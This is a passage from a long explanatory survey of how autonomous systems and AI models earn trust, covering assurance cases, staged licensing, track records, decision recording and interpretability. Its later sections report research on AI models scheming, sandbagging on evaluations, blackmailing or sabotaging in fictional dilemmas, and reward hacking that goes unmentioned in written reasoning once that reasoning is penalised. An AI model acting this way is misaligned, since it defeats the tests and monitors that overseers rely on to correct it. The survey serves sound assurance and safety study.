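Studies of people who write and review assurance cases provide more evidence about their habits than about results. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who had worked on real cases. Their most common ways of judging a case were review (often by colleagues), searching for defeaters, and comparing it with checklists. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones. They also complained of extra work, poor guidance, and results that depended on who did the assessment. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts, so the sample may over-represent people who like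 assurance cases. The interviews also could not show whether confident reviewers were right.

### The charge of rationalisation

Critics, including Leveson, say that an assurance case often justifies a decision that people have already made. The writer knows which conclusion the customer wants and looks for evidence to support it, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Haddon-Cave similarly called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) states in its abstract that research has shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of this bias.

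Haddon-Cave cites a list of traps compiled by Tim Kelly, an expert on safety cases. One is the "apologetic" safety case, written for a product that is too expensive to redesign. Its authors admit that something doesn't quite work as intended and then explain why this is acceptable. Each explanation may be reasonable, but the authors would probably have found one for almost any fault. By the standard used earlier for principled evidence, such a case provides little evidence, because it would look much the same if the system were unfit.

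Defenders have several replies. Habli and colleagues reject the idea that engineers always write safety cases at the end of a project, though they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Feakins and colleagues say it is good practice to start the case when development starts. At that stage, the rover team could respond to the soft-sand defeater by redesigning the wheels, whereas a month before launch they would be under great pressure to call the risk acceptable.

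Another reply is to look for bias deliberately. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists, among the doubts to address, the possibility that personal bias has affected the case. But people are poorly placed to detect their own bias, so a stronger safeguard is to have outsiders try to show that the system is unsafe. Leveson herself recommends that attitude. The outsiders' task is much easier when the developer has written down an argument, because they can attack each step. They can prevent harm only if the official who decides whether to accept the case is free to reject it.

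### Safety cases for frontier AI

Since 2024, developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have become more interested in safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their safety policies. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Google DeepMind's researchers argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, without trying to prove that it had good intentions. They claimed that a model would need two abilities to cause such harm. One is situational awareness, which roughly means understanding what it is and where it is running, and the other is stealth equal to that of the best humans. They used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

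Six outside reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to examine this case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They praised it as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model, but found important gaps, starting with the top claim. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose a definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. It was also unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" could mean use by any of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

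The reviewers looked for counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a bad software release sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so CrowdStrike is the better example. Both incidents were accidents, so they leave open how easily someone could cause such harm on purpose without hiding it, but they show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks.

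Barrett and colleagues judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. One reason is that Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test.

The possibility of sandbagging also makes it misleading to multiply probabilities, because both sets of tests assume that the model did its best. The argument seems to have two chances of being right, because it treats a model as harmless if it lacks either stealth or situational awareness. But a model that understood its situation and could hide its abilities might deliberately fail both sets of tests, so the tests are least informative about the models they are meant to detect.

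Google DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself and said that its case would still hold for the near future. The reviewers found no estimate of the remaining risks and no explanation of why those risks were acceptable. They also wanted evidence about the company's procedures and organisation, because established industries such as aviation and nuclear power never approve a product based on tests alone.

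The review has its own limits. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or published it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a decision. One of the six reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, so departures from its preferred format matter less as findings than the undefined terms and the counterexamples. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind. They say the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. The most comparable work they know of is by METR, a research organisation that reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and March 2026.

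Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that most of the proposals they surveyed for frontier AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release, when the developer argues that the model is safe because tests found no dangerous ability. Aircraft makers test engines too, for instance against bird strikes, but those tests are one step in an argument that begins with the design. The comparison is imperfect, because AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. They can still make decisions before training, such as leaving information about biological weapons out of the training data.

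Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that writing safety cases for AI harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Their reply describes safety cases as engineers intend them better than it describes cases written just before release.

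Even a good case for a frontier model may not stay valid for long. It depends on the model lacking situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, but Barrett and colleagues note that these abilities also make a product more useful, so developers are working to increase them. They recommend that such a case state what behaviour would make it invalid. Their review took about four person-months for one round of comments, and they leave open whether reviewers could work fast enough for companies under intense commercial pressure to release new models.

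## Track records and licences granted in stages

Nobody tests pilots or doctors in every situation they could meet, yet most people think it reasonable to license them. Autonomous machines might earn permission in a similar way, by passing exams and then building up a record. A driving examiner decides about a new driver in under an hour, whereas reviewers spent about four person-months on Google DeepMind's safety case.

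### The comparison with people

The argument is that people who pass a good exam deserve a licence, even though examiners can test them in only a tiny fraction of the situations they will face. A machine that passes an equally demanding exam would therefore deserve one too.

Naval aviation approves aircraft and pilots differently. According to *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, officials clear an aircraft through an engineering process, but a military pilot qualifies largely because the commanding officer trusts them to decide well when something goes wrong. An aircraft that flies itself would seem to need both kinds of approval, and it is unclear what the second would be based on.

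A short driving exam proves almost nothing about rare failures. By the 3/r bound, a ten-mile road test without a crash shows only that the driver crashes less often than about once in three miles. The licence is justified mostly by knowledge about people in general. Millions of earlier drivers passed similar tests, and their accident records show how such people usually drive afterwards. The examiner can also assume that a 17-year-old candidate wants to avoid crashing and has learned from experience that a child may run after a ball. Most driving tests cover only eyesight, traffic rules and the physical skills of driving, according to the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* The tests can leave out common sense because nearly every candidate has it.

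No such population exists for a new machine, and its abilities may be uneven. People who can do something hard can usually do the easier version, so an exam can concentrate on hard cases. Concentrating on hard cases is unsafe with software, since one of Wan and Wang's models passed the harshest tests and failed a milder one.

Copying a machine also changes the risk. Suppose that 1% of candidates who pass an exam have a serious hidden weakness. Of 1,000 people who pass, about ten will have one, and the weaknesses will mostly differ. If an army buys 1,000 copies of a machine that passed, there is a 99% chance that none of them has such a weakness and a 1% chance that they all have the same one. The average number with a weakness is ten in both cases, but only the machines could all fail at once, for example when it snows.

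Copying also lets examiners test many copies at once and lets a correction reach the whole fleet. Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, researchers at the University of Michigan, favoured a licensing test for self-driving cars, partly because sensors, maps and software differ between manufacturers. Those differences are a good reason to examine every design, but they don't mean that passing a test is enough.

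*Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests in its abstract that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. This may well be true of public trust. But if people assume that a pass means as much for a machine as for a person, the exam will lead them to overtrust the machine.

### Evidence-based licensure

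In 2016 the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, proposed a licensing scheme for machines that relies on much more than an exam. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) starts from the limits on an ordinary driving licence, which covers certain vehicles on public roads for certain purposes. Under the scheme, an authority would permit a particular system to carry out specified missions in specified environments, operated in a specified way. A team of people and machines would often hold the licence.

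One example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. Strong winds push it off course and make it misjudge its speed, which is most dangerous near trees, buildings and power lines. The licensing authority might first license it for light winds over flat ground. Later it would allow either stronger winds or obstacles, but not both, before allowing general use. The middle step matters because a fault may appear only when two conditions occur together, and a good record with each separately would not reveal it.

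The evidence for each licence could include proofs, test results, earlier approval of individual parts, and operating history in similar conditions. Testers would also compare the system's behaviour with an independent standard, which Tate and colleagues call a normative oracle. The oracle can score an outcome even when the best action isn't known in advance. For example, a tester can easily recognise that a vehicle is stuck, even though choosing a path through rough ground is difficult. This partly solves the problem of testing without an expected answer, though it works less well when a bad decision happens to turn out fine.

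The system can enter service once it is licensed for a useful set of operations, such as daytime flights in fair weather. Testing continues during those flights, and the data helps the authority decide whether to widen the licence.

A licence limits the conditions that the track record can cover. A drone restricted to light winds has no record in strong ones, so every extension of its licence needs other evidence, such as simulation or flights at a test range. Granting the licence in stages helps mainly by keeping each extension small and limiting the damage if the authority has misjudged it.

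The authority should also be independent of the system's developers and commanders. A later IDA summary notes that some military safety boards already act essentially as certifying bodies, but that their work is not well integrated with development and other testing. Tate and colleagues also acknowledged that in 2016 there was little practical guidance even on combining licences for separate modules into one for the whole system. The general idea has since entered official advice, and the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends accumulating evidence over repeated tests and continually rechecking whether a system is trustworthy.

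### Graded autonomy

Some tasks are too dangerous to test live and too complicated to simulate convincingly. *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a later IDA report (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of a robot neurosurgeon. Brains and diseases vary so much between patients that a simulation could hardly replace real operations, but a mistake in a real operation could kill the patient.

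Hospitals have the same problem with every human surgeon. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, begin with low-risk tasks under supervision. Their supervisors ask what they would do in harder cases, and give them more independence and riskier work as they show competence. Porter and colleagues recommend a similar process for machines. For an autonomous fighter, it might go like this:

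1. Testers certify the aircraft for reconnaissance only, although it already has the software for other tasks.
2. On reconnaissance missions, it records when it would have made an electronic attack on enemy equipment, but does not attack.
3. Evaluators examine these "shadow" decisions. If they are good enough, the aircraft may make such attacks, but a person must approve each one.
4. If that goes well, the evaluators reduce supervision and consider the next riskier task.

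A resident improves with practice, but the machine may not. Fortune (2015) reports that Sivak and Schoettle likewise argued that driving in good conditions does not prepare an autonomous car for bad ones. Unless the car learns from experience, they said, only a software upgrade will. Porter and colleagues accept that the software may stay unchanged through all the stages. In that case, the stages let evaluators find out how good the machine already is but do not improve it.

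Shadow decisions provide realistic evidence at little risk, but they show only what the software would have done first. If the software would have turned to attack, the enemy never reacts to that turn, so there is no record of how the software would have handled the reaction. The method should therefore work better for single judgements, such as identifying a target, than for a long fight. Reconnaissance missions may also contain few of the situations that arise in an attack.

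None of this works unless the aircraft records its own inputs and decisions. Porter and colleagues want the military to formally require such recording in nearly all autonomous systems. The American Patriot batteries of 1991 had no such recording.

### Satellites and Mars rovers

Space agencies have often gained experience with autonomy where a failure would do little harm. The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment put decision-making software on an Earth-observing satellite. Freed and colleagues report that NASA allowed the software on board only after the satellite had completed its main mission. NASA made a similar compromise with Remote Agent, giving it two weeks in a non-critical period.

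Mars rover operators gave autonomy in stages to AEGIS, software that selects targets for a rover's instruments. According to Hobbs and colleagues, they let it plan more and more of the steps in an observation before they let it carry one out. Driving became more autonomous partly because the rovers could stop safely. Curiosity's software checks the rover's condition eight times a second during a drive and stops it if, for example, it tilts too far. This form of runtime assurance makes it practical to build a track record, because most mistakes lead only to a delay.

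Curiosity had driven about 6.2% of its distance autonomously, compared with about 90% for its successor, Perseverance, by late 2024, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). The difference partly reflects the rovers' hardware and software, not just growing trust. Small, sharp rocks were making holes in Curiosity's wheels, and its self-driving software did not avoid them, as an engineer explains in *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*, from JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates both rovers. Perseverance has tougher wheels, a second computer and better software.

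*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also reports that over 90% of the 42.3 kilometres Perseverance had driven by December 2025 was autonomous. But its breakdown shows that the rover was free to steer around obstacles for 75% of the distance and followed a path sent from Earth for another 23%. The 90% figure may include stretches where the rover mapped the ground but kept to the path it was sent.

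People still plan Perseverance's activities each day and mark areas that the rover must stay in or keep out of, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). In December 2025 they handed over part of that work too, when an AI system that can interpret images planned routes for two drives (JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026)). By August 2026 Perseverance was about to pass Opportunity's record of 45.16 kilometres, the farthest any vehicle had driven on another world, in a third of the time (Ars Technica's *The first self-driving vehicle on Mars has proven to be a smashing success* (2026)).

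Even this long record depends heavily on the terrain. Perseverance measures its movement by tracking features in camera images, and by December 2025 this had worked 99.83% of the time. But 34 of the failures, or 42% of the total, happened on one 75-metre stretch of almost featureless ground. Per metre, failures were about 400 times as common there as on the rest of the route. Planners expected little trouble on another slope because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed easily before, but it was so loose that many drives ended early.

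On the third drive across the featureless stretch, planners told the rover to carry on despite repeated tracking failures, as long as the tracking succeeded once every 20 metres. They allowed this because the ground had proved firm and the rover could free itself even if its wheels turned for 20 metres without moving it forward, not because of the tracking record, which was terrible there. Maimone and colleagues describe a similar approach to the rover's motors. When NASA wanted to extend the rover's total distance to as much as 100 kilometres, five times the original plan, engineers ran the motors on Earth for the equivalent of 150. The work also showed that the rover was using its brakes much more than the engineers' model had assumed.

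### Readiness levels

NASA has long rated new technology on a scale from 1, a basic idea, to 9, a system proven in real missions. Hobbs and colleagues adapted this scale for autonomy in the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, which they developed with a group from NASA, the US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office. A system gets one rating for its technical maturity, including how well it has performed, how realistic its trials were and how well operators can work with it, and another for who finds its performance acceptable and understandable. Some of the levels are listed below, with examples from their imaginary satellite that learns to dock with another.

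| Level | Technical readiness | Trust readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The software docks a highly simplified simulated satellite | The designer understands its performance |
| 5 | It runs in real time on ground equipment that imitates a spacecraft | An operator accepts and understands its performance in simulation |
| 7 | A real satellite in orbit practises docking with one that exists only in a computer | An operator accepts and understands its performance in the setting where it will work |
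| 9 | It has succeeded in missions for several programmes | The whole community of operators accepts and understands its performance, including under conditions known to cause errors |

Rating trust and maturity separately makes it easy to see when people trust an immature system too much or a mature one too little. Hobbs and colleagues also describe trials that could come between simulation and real docking. Two satellites 50 kilometres apart might behave as though they were one kilometre apart, so a wrong move would not cause a collision.

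The levels are better for planning than for estimating risk. Level 9 requires success in several programmes, but a record of three missions would provide very different evidence about the failure rate than a record of 300. The trust scale measures whether operators accept a system, and a whole community of operators can be wrong, as the Army was about Patriot's automatic mode.

### Software that is "proven in use"

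Engineers often want to reuse software that has run for years without trouble because it is "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a client with logs of an operating system performing a particular function for about 100 million hours without failing. The client wants to use the system where at most one failure per 10 million hours is allowed. By the 3/r bound, 30 million hours without failure would be enough.

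Ladkin and Littlewood reply that the calculation is valid only under strict conditions:

- Each input must come up exactly as often in the new use as in the old.
- The logs must include every failure.
- Each run must start from a known state, unaffected by earlier runs.
- The software must always give the same output for the same input, and its chance of failure must stay constant.
- No unrecorded feature of the surroundings may have influenced the results.

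Two examples show how easily these conditions fail. Some software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. If that combination never occurred in the old use but sometimes does in the new one, the software will fail despite its perfect record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a jammer.

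Failures can also go unrecorded when software corrects them by itself. Tate and colleagues cite a routine on the Boeing 787 that repaired misaligned packets of transponder data. Nobody monitored the routine during testing, so the developers didn't know how often it made repairs or how long recovery took.

An autonomous system cannot meet the first condition literally, because a rover never receives exactly the same images twice. Ladkin and Littlewood say it is a mystery to them how anyone could show that even an operating system meets it. But if future missions roughly match past ones, the record can still support an approximate claim. Suppose a vehicle's record supports a failure rate below one mission in 1,000, and one future mission in 200 will involve something absent from the record. If the vehicle failed on all of these, its failure rate could be as high as about six in 1,000. That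 may be tolerable for delivering supplies, but the same difference would make the record almost worthless as support for a claimed failure rate of one in a billion.

Counting whole missions helps meet the third condition. If engineers reset the software completely before each mission, they can treat everything it receives on that mission as one long input. A system that keeps learning does not meet the condition, and its chance of failure may also change. In war, the enemy's tactics change too, so a weapon's past record can stop being a good guide to its reliability even if its software stays the same.

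### An update after a thousand good missions

If a supply vehicle completes 1,000 missions without a serious failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate of serious failure is below three in 1,000. If the developer then installs new software, the count of good missions returns to zero under Littlewood's cautious rule. NASA's definition of qualification, which Hobbs and colleagues quote, has a similar limit. It covers any number of identical craft, but only while the design stays the same.

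Much of the record is still useful after an update because it covers things the update didn't change. The missions showed how often the vehicle meets floods, crowds and blocked roads, an operational profile that testers usually lack. They also provided evidence about the brakes, the sensors and the crew's procedures. If the update leaves a separate monitor unchanged, any proof about that monitor remains valid.

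Some evidence about the decisions may also remain valid if the vehicle recorded all its inputs. Engineers can run the new version on the recordings and compare its decisions with the old version's. If every decision on a mission is the same, the mission would have ended the same way. Suppose this is true of 990 out of 1,000 missions. On the other ten, the new version would have acted differently, and the recordings cannot show what would have happened next. If engineers cannot settle those cases by simulation or analysis, they can count all ten as failures. The recordings would then support a failure rate below about 17 in 1,000, which is weaker than before but much better than nothing.

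This works only if the developers did not use the same recordings to develop the update. If they tuned the software to do well on them, or trained a neural network with them, success on those missions would be much weaker evidence of success on new ones. Exact matches may also be rare, since slightly different steering soon leads to different camera images. Engineers would have to show that small differences are harmless, which is risky when a system's decisions can change abruptly with small changes in input.

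Without recordings, the assessor has to judge how likely the update is to have done harm. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that it introduced a fault that ruins one mission in ten. That possibility alone adds 5% × 10%, or five failures per 1,000 missions, which is more than the limit that the old record supported. Fifty successful missions with the new version would reduce her estimate of the probability of a fault from 5% to about 0.03%. But if the fault would ruin only one mission in 1,000, the same fifty missions would reduce it only to about 4.8%. A short trial after an update will therefore probably miss a fault that rarely causes failures, even though it can detect one that often does.

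Even a small change to one part of a system can affect another. On Perseverance, engineers adjusted some settings to stop the brakes from engaging too abruptly. The rover's steering motors then began to report faults on easy ground, which the engineers traced to the adjustment and fixed with a further change of settings. The rover's safeguards and slow pace gave them time to investigate that they might not have with a vehicle in combat.

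Fleet owners can install an update on a few vehicles first, so that a new fault does not reach every vehicle at once. Tate and colleagues point out that each design change takes effort both to make and to license, and the new licence may set different limits. They would like to reuse evidence about the unchanged parts, but this requires showing that the new part does not affect them. That is easier for a new radio than for a retrained neural network, which may respond differently to almost any input.

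Tate and colleagues conclude in the companion volume that most systems that learn in service would need continuous certification, because their performance will probably change after they are first certified. Testers could repeat key tests at fixed intervals, or whenever a monitor detects that a system's decisions are moving away from the expected standard. If the tests show that the system can safely handle fewer missions than before, its owners may be able to reset it to the version the authority originally licensed.

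## Understanding how the system reaches its decisions

A system's track record is a weak guide to how it will act in situations unlike those it has already faced. People can predict each other in unfamiliar situations because they know what the other person wants and how that person weighs a situation. We might be able to predict what a machine will do in untested situations the same way, if we know what goals it pursues and how it weighs a situation.

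Suppose a supply vehicle scores each route by adding the travel time in minutes to 500 times the estimated chance of an ambush, then takes the route with the lowest score. The northern route takes 40 minutes and has a 5% chance of an ambush, so it scores 65. The southern route takes 55 minutes and has a 1% chance, so it scores 60, and the vehicle goes south. Anyone who knows the rule can work out which of any two routes the vehicle would choose, including roads it has never driven. They can also criticise the rule without running a test. For example, the vehicle would accept an extra percentage point of ambush risk to save just over five minutes, which a commander might find reckless.

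Predicting the vehicle's choice requires knowing its estimates as well as its rule. If dust hides the signs of an ambush and the vehicle estimates the risk on the northern route at only 1%, it gives that route a penalty of 45 and goes north. Learned systems pose a further problem because nobody wrote their rules down.

### The facets of transparency

Lyons and colleagues want people and machines to share an awareness of the situation and understand each other's intent. They divide the information this requires into several facets, which the table applies to the supply vehicle.

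| Facet | What people need to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | The machine's purpose, priorities and way of dealing with people | It gives up a delivery rather than endanger bystanders |
| Task | Its goals, progress, mistakes and limits | It has missed a turn and will arrive ten minutes late |
| Analytic | How it calculates, and why it might be wrong | It weighs the risk of an ambush against delay |
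| Environment | What it has detected, and how conditions limit it | Dust has halved the range of its cameras |
| Teamwork | Who does what, and when control changes hands | The crew choose the destination and the vehicle chooses the route |

They also list a sixth facet, the state of the human partner, but do not develop it.

Designers, testers and users need to understand different things about how a system reaches its decisions. Lyons and colleagues want designers to be able to trace the system's behaviour back to the code, testers to check it against the system's principles in varied situations, and users to understand why errors happen. They suggest teaching users about the system's calculations mainly during training, since the details could overload someone in the middle of a demanding task.

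The intention and analytic facets matter most for predicting untested behaviour. They are also the hardest to supply for a neural network, because people can learn little from its code about why it gave a particular answer. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that the most promising kinds of AI are the least naturally understandable.

### Training that checks principles

Lyons and colleagues propose scenario-based training to find out whether a machine follows its stated principles. People and the machine work together through exercises that get harder as the trainees improve. At first, instructors may slow the action down or point out something the trainees missed. Later they offer less help and may ask trainees to explain why the machine's actions differed from its original intention.

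Some exercises should include poor radio links, conflicting goals or morally contentious choices. When a principle is easy to follow, an exercise is a weak test of whether the machine follows it, because the machine might do the same thing for another reason.

For example, the supply vehicle might have the principle that it never endangers bystanders to save time. In one exercise, a crowd blocks the road and the vehicle takes a detour. The detour fits both this principle and a rule to avoid obstacles. A better exercise would place the crowd close beside a clear road. The obstacle rule would let the vehicle drive past at full speed, whereas the principle would make it slow down or go another way.

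Testers can distinguish only between explanations they have thought of, and the results of any finite set of exercises fit many explanations. The method is still a proposal, and Lyons and colleagues report no trial of it. But it makes better use of a limited number of tests, because testers learn more from one exercise that distinguishes between two explanations than from many whose results fit both.

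### Recording judgements during tests

Testers can learn more from each exercise if the machine records its internal judgements. Sparrow and colleagues divide decision-making into perception, reasoning and the selection of an action. They point out that testers cannot tell from a bad result alone which of these went wrong.

Their discussion of the fatal Uber crash, written before the official investigation had finished, gives several possible explanations, each of which calls for a different repair. The software might have mistaken the woman who was killed for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged her position. It might have seen her correctly but predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Or it might have recognised the danger and left the response to the driver. It turned out that the software kept changing its classification of her and so never determined where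 she was going.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends storing sensor readings, the machine's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision, which it calls "cognitive instrumentation". Testers can then also count a right action taken for a wrong reason as a failure.

In an invented example, testers send 300 people dressed as farmers past an armed vehicle, and it never fires. By the 3/r bound, they can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than 1% of farmers in such conditions. They then look at the judgement the vehicle recorded each time.

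| Recorded judgement | Trials | Judged by action | Judged by reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 270 | Pass | Pass |
| Combatant, but outside the permitted firing area | 30 | Pass | Fail |

In 30 trials the vehicle held its fire only because the farmer was outside the permitted area. It would probably have fired on about one in ten farmers inside that area. A commander could have removed the farmer's protection by moving the boundary to include him.

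Recording a system's intermediate judgments can also shorten testing. Suppose a vehicle harms a farmer only if it both misclassifies him and misjudges its own position, and each error happens once in 1,000 trials. If the errors are independent, they coincide once in a million trials. Testers would need three million clean trials to support that rate directly, but only about 3,000 to support the rate for each error. As with separately written programs, the combined estimate is too low if something makes both errors more likely at once.

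The records can be hard to interpret. Sparrow and colleagues expect a machine's internal picture of the world to look nothing like a person's, so testers have to translate it before they can compare it with the facts. Testers also have to decide which mistakes matter for the mission, since some are harmless, such as a supply vehicle mistaking a cow for a horse.

The system's internal picture can also be accurate but incomplete. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that brakes using only feedback on how well its wheels grip. It might brake much better on ice if it also used the temperature. Its records would contain no false judgement, so testers would have to notice that the temperature was missing.

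The guidebook adds that recording costs money and can produce more data than testers can handle. It warns that, for AI components, the records may still not make the system understandable.

The recorded judgement must also be the one that controls the action. Testers can check this in simulation by changing "civilian" to "combatant" in the vehicle's memory and leaving everything else the same. If the vehicle's behaviour doesn't change when it should, something other than the recorded label is controlling it.

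### Whether explanations help users

Good records help testers, who have weeks to study them, but a user may have only seconds. The user needs an explanation that raises trust when the machine is right and lowers it when the machine is wrong. Although more explanation is not always better, Lyons and colleagues cite several studies in which people judged an automated aid more accurately after learning how it worked or why it might fail.

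Sparrow and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Barnes with RoboLeader, a software agent that helped people guide a convoy of robotic vehicles in a simulation. One group of participants learned only that RoboLeader recommended a new route. A second group also learned the reason, such as dense fog, and a third learned both the reason and when RoboLeader had obtained the information. People and software performed best together when participants received the reason without the time. Participants who also received the time had too much to process and relied on RoboLeader too heavily. This is a little surprising, because knowing that a fog report is an hour old ought to make people more cautious.

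Lyons and colleagues describe a second experiment, in which a robot guided people to a meeting room in a virtual building. If the robot made navigation errors on the way, people tended not to follow it when an emergency began. An apology or explanation made no difference if the robot gave it immediately after the error, but restored trust completely if it came just before people chose whether to follow.

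The robot found its way equally well in both cases, so the timing changed people's trust without changing the robot's trustworthiness. This result is useful to a company that wants people to use its robot, but it is a concern for anyone who wants people's trust to match how well the robot performs.

Researchers can detect this problem by counting separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Suppose an aid gives right advice in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, users accept 70 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 78 and 18. Users now accept eight more right answers but also eight more wrong ones, so the rise in total acceptance from 80 cases to 96 could be mistaken for success.

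### Teaching principles to a language model

A programmer wrote the rule in the supply vehicle's planner, so it holds on every road. A language model learns its principles from training, and they may not hold in situations unlike those it was trained on.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Without additional training, it misbehaved in 22% of the tests. They then trained versions of it on different sets of examples. The set sizes below are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

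| Additional training | Size (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusing, with more reasoning about ethics and values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the second row all showed the right action but helped only a little. Adding the reasons helped much more. The result in the last row is the most relevant to untested situations, because in those examples the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, while in the tests Claude itself had to act, using software tools. The advice also had to be good. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic had written for it, the rate of misbehaviour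 was 19%.

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

In other experiments, researchers trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not focus on blackmail. The improvement persisted through later training.

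These results show that a trained principle can carry over to unfamiliar situations, but not how far. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on the name. Even after training on the documents, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim to fully understand why their methods work, and they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test.

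Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a member of the same company's interpretability team, gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues looked for methods that generalize and measured the best of them on particular tests, while Lindsey describes what often happens. A developer who has taught a model a principle therefore still needs evidence from situations very different from those used in training.

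Good behaviour during training does not show which principle a system is following. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they should behave and then trained them on identical examples. Two such models could end up with different values, so someone who saw only the examples could not have predicted which values each would adopt.

### Written reasoning as evidence

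Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not reliably explain why they act as they do. The text is also the model's output, and unlike the classification in the armed vehicle's memory, it may not contain the judgement that controls the action. Anthropic at first relied too heavily on such text when it investigated the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

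Training can widen the gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example involving reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning.

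Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

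If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260, the number the model mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801, and the number it did not mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. A reviewer who relied on the written reasoning would have seen about 10% fewer hacks, even though the total had risen.

Written reasoning is still useful, especially if developers do not train on it. At the start of Google's run, the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its hacks in its reasoning. When the reasoning mentions a shortcut, that is good evidence that the model took one, but the lack of any mention is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

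Even without such a penalty, visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what the most advanced models will do, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026. One reason, according to Lindsey, is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so readers can see less of its reasoning.

### What interpretability can support

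Interpretability researchers try to learn how a neural network works from its internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. If they could explain these activations completely, they might be able to predict a learned system's behavior almost as well as that of the supply vehicle, which follows a written rule.

Two leading teams have, for now, moved away from seeking a full understanding of neural networks. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team used to work mainly toward this, but now favours research likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Neither change proves that a full explanation is impossible, but nobody should count on having one when deciding whether to rely on a current system.

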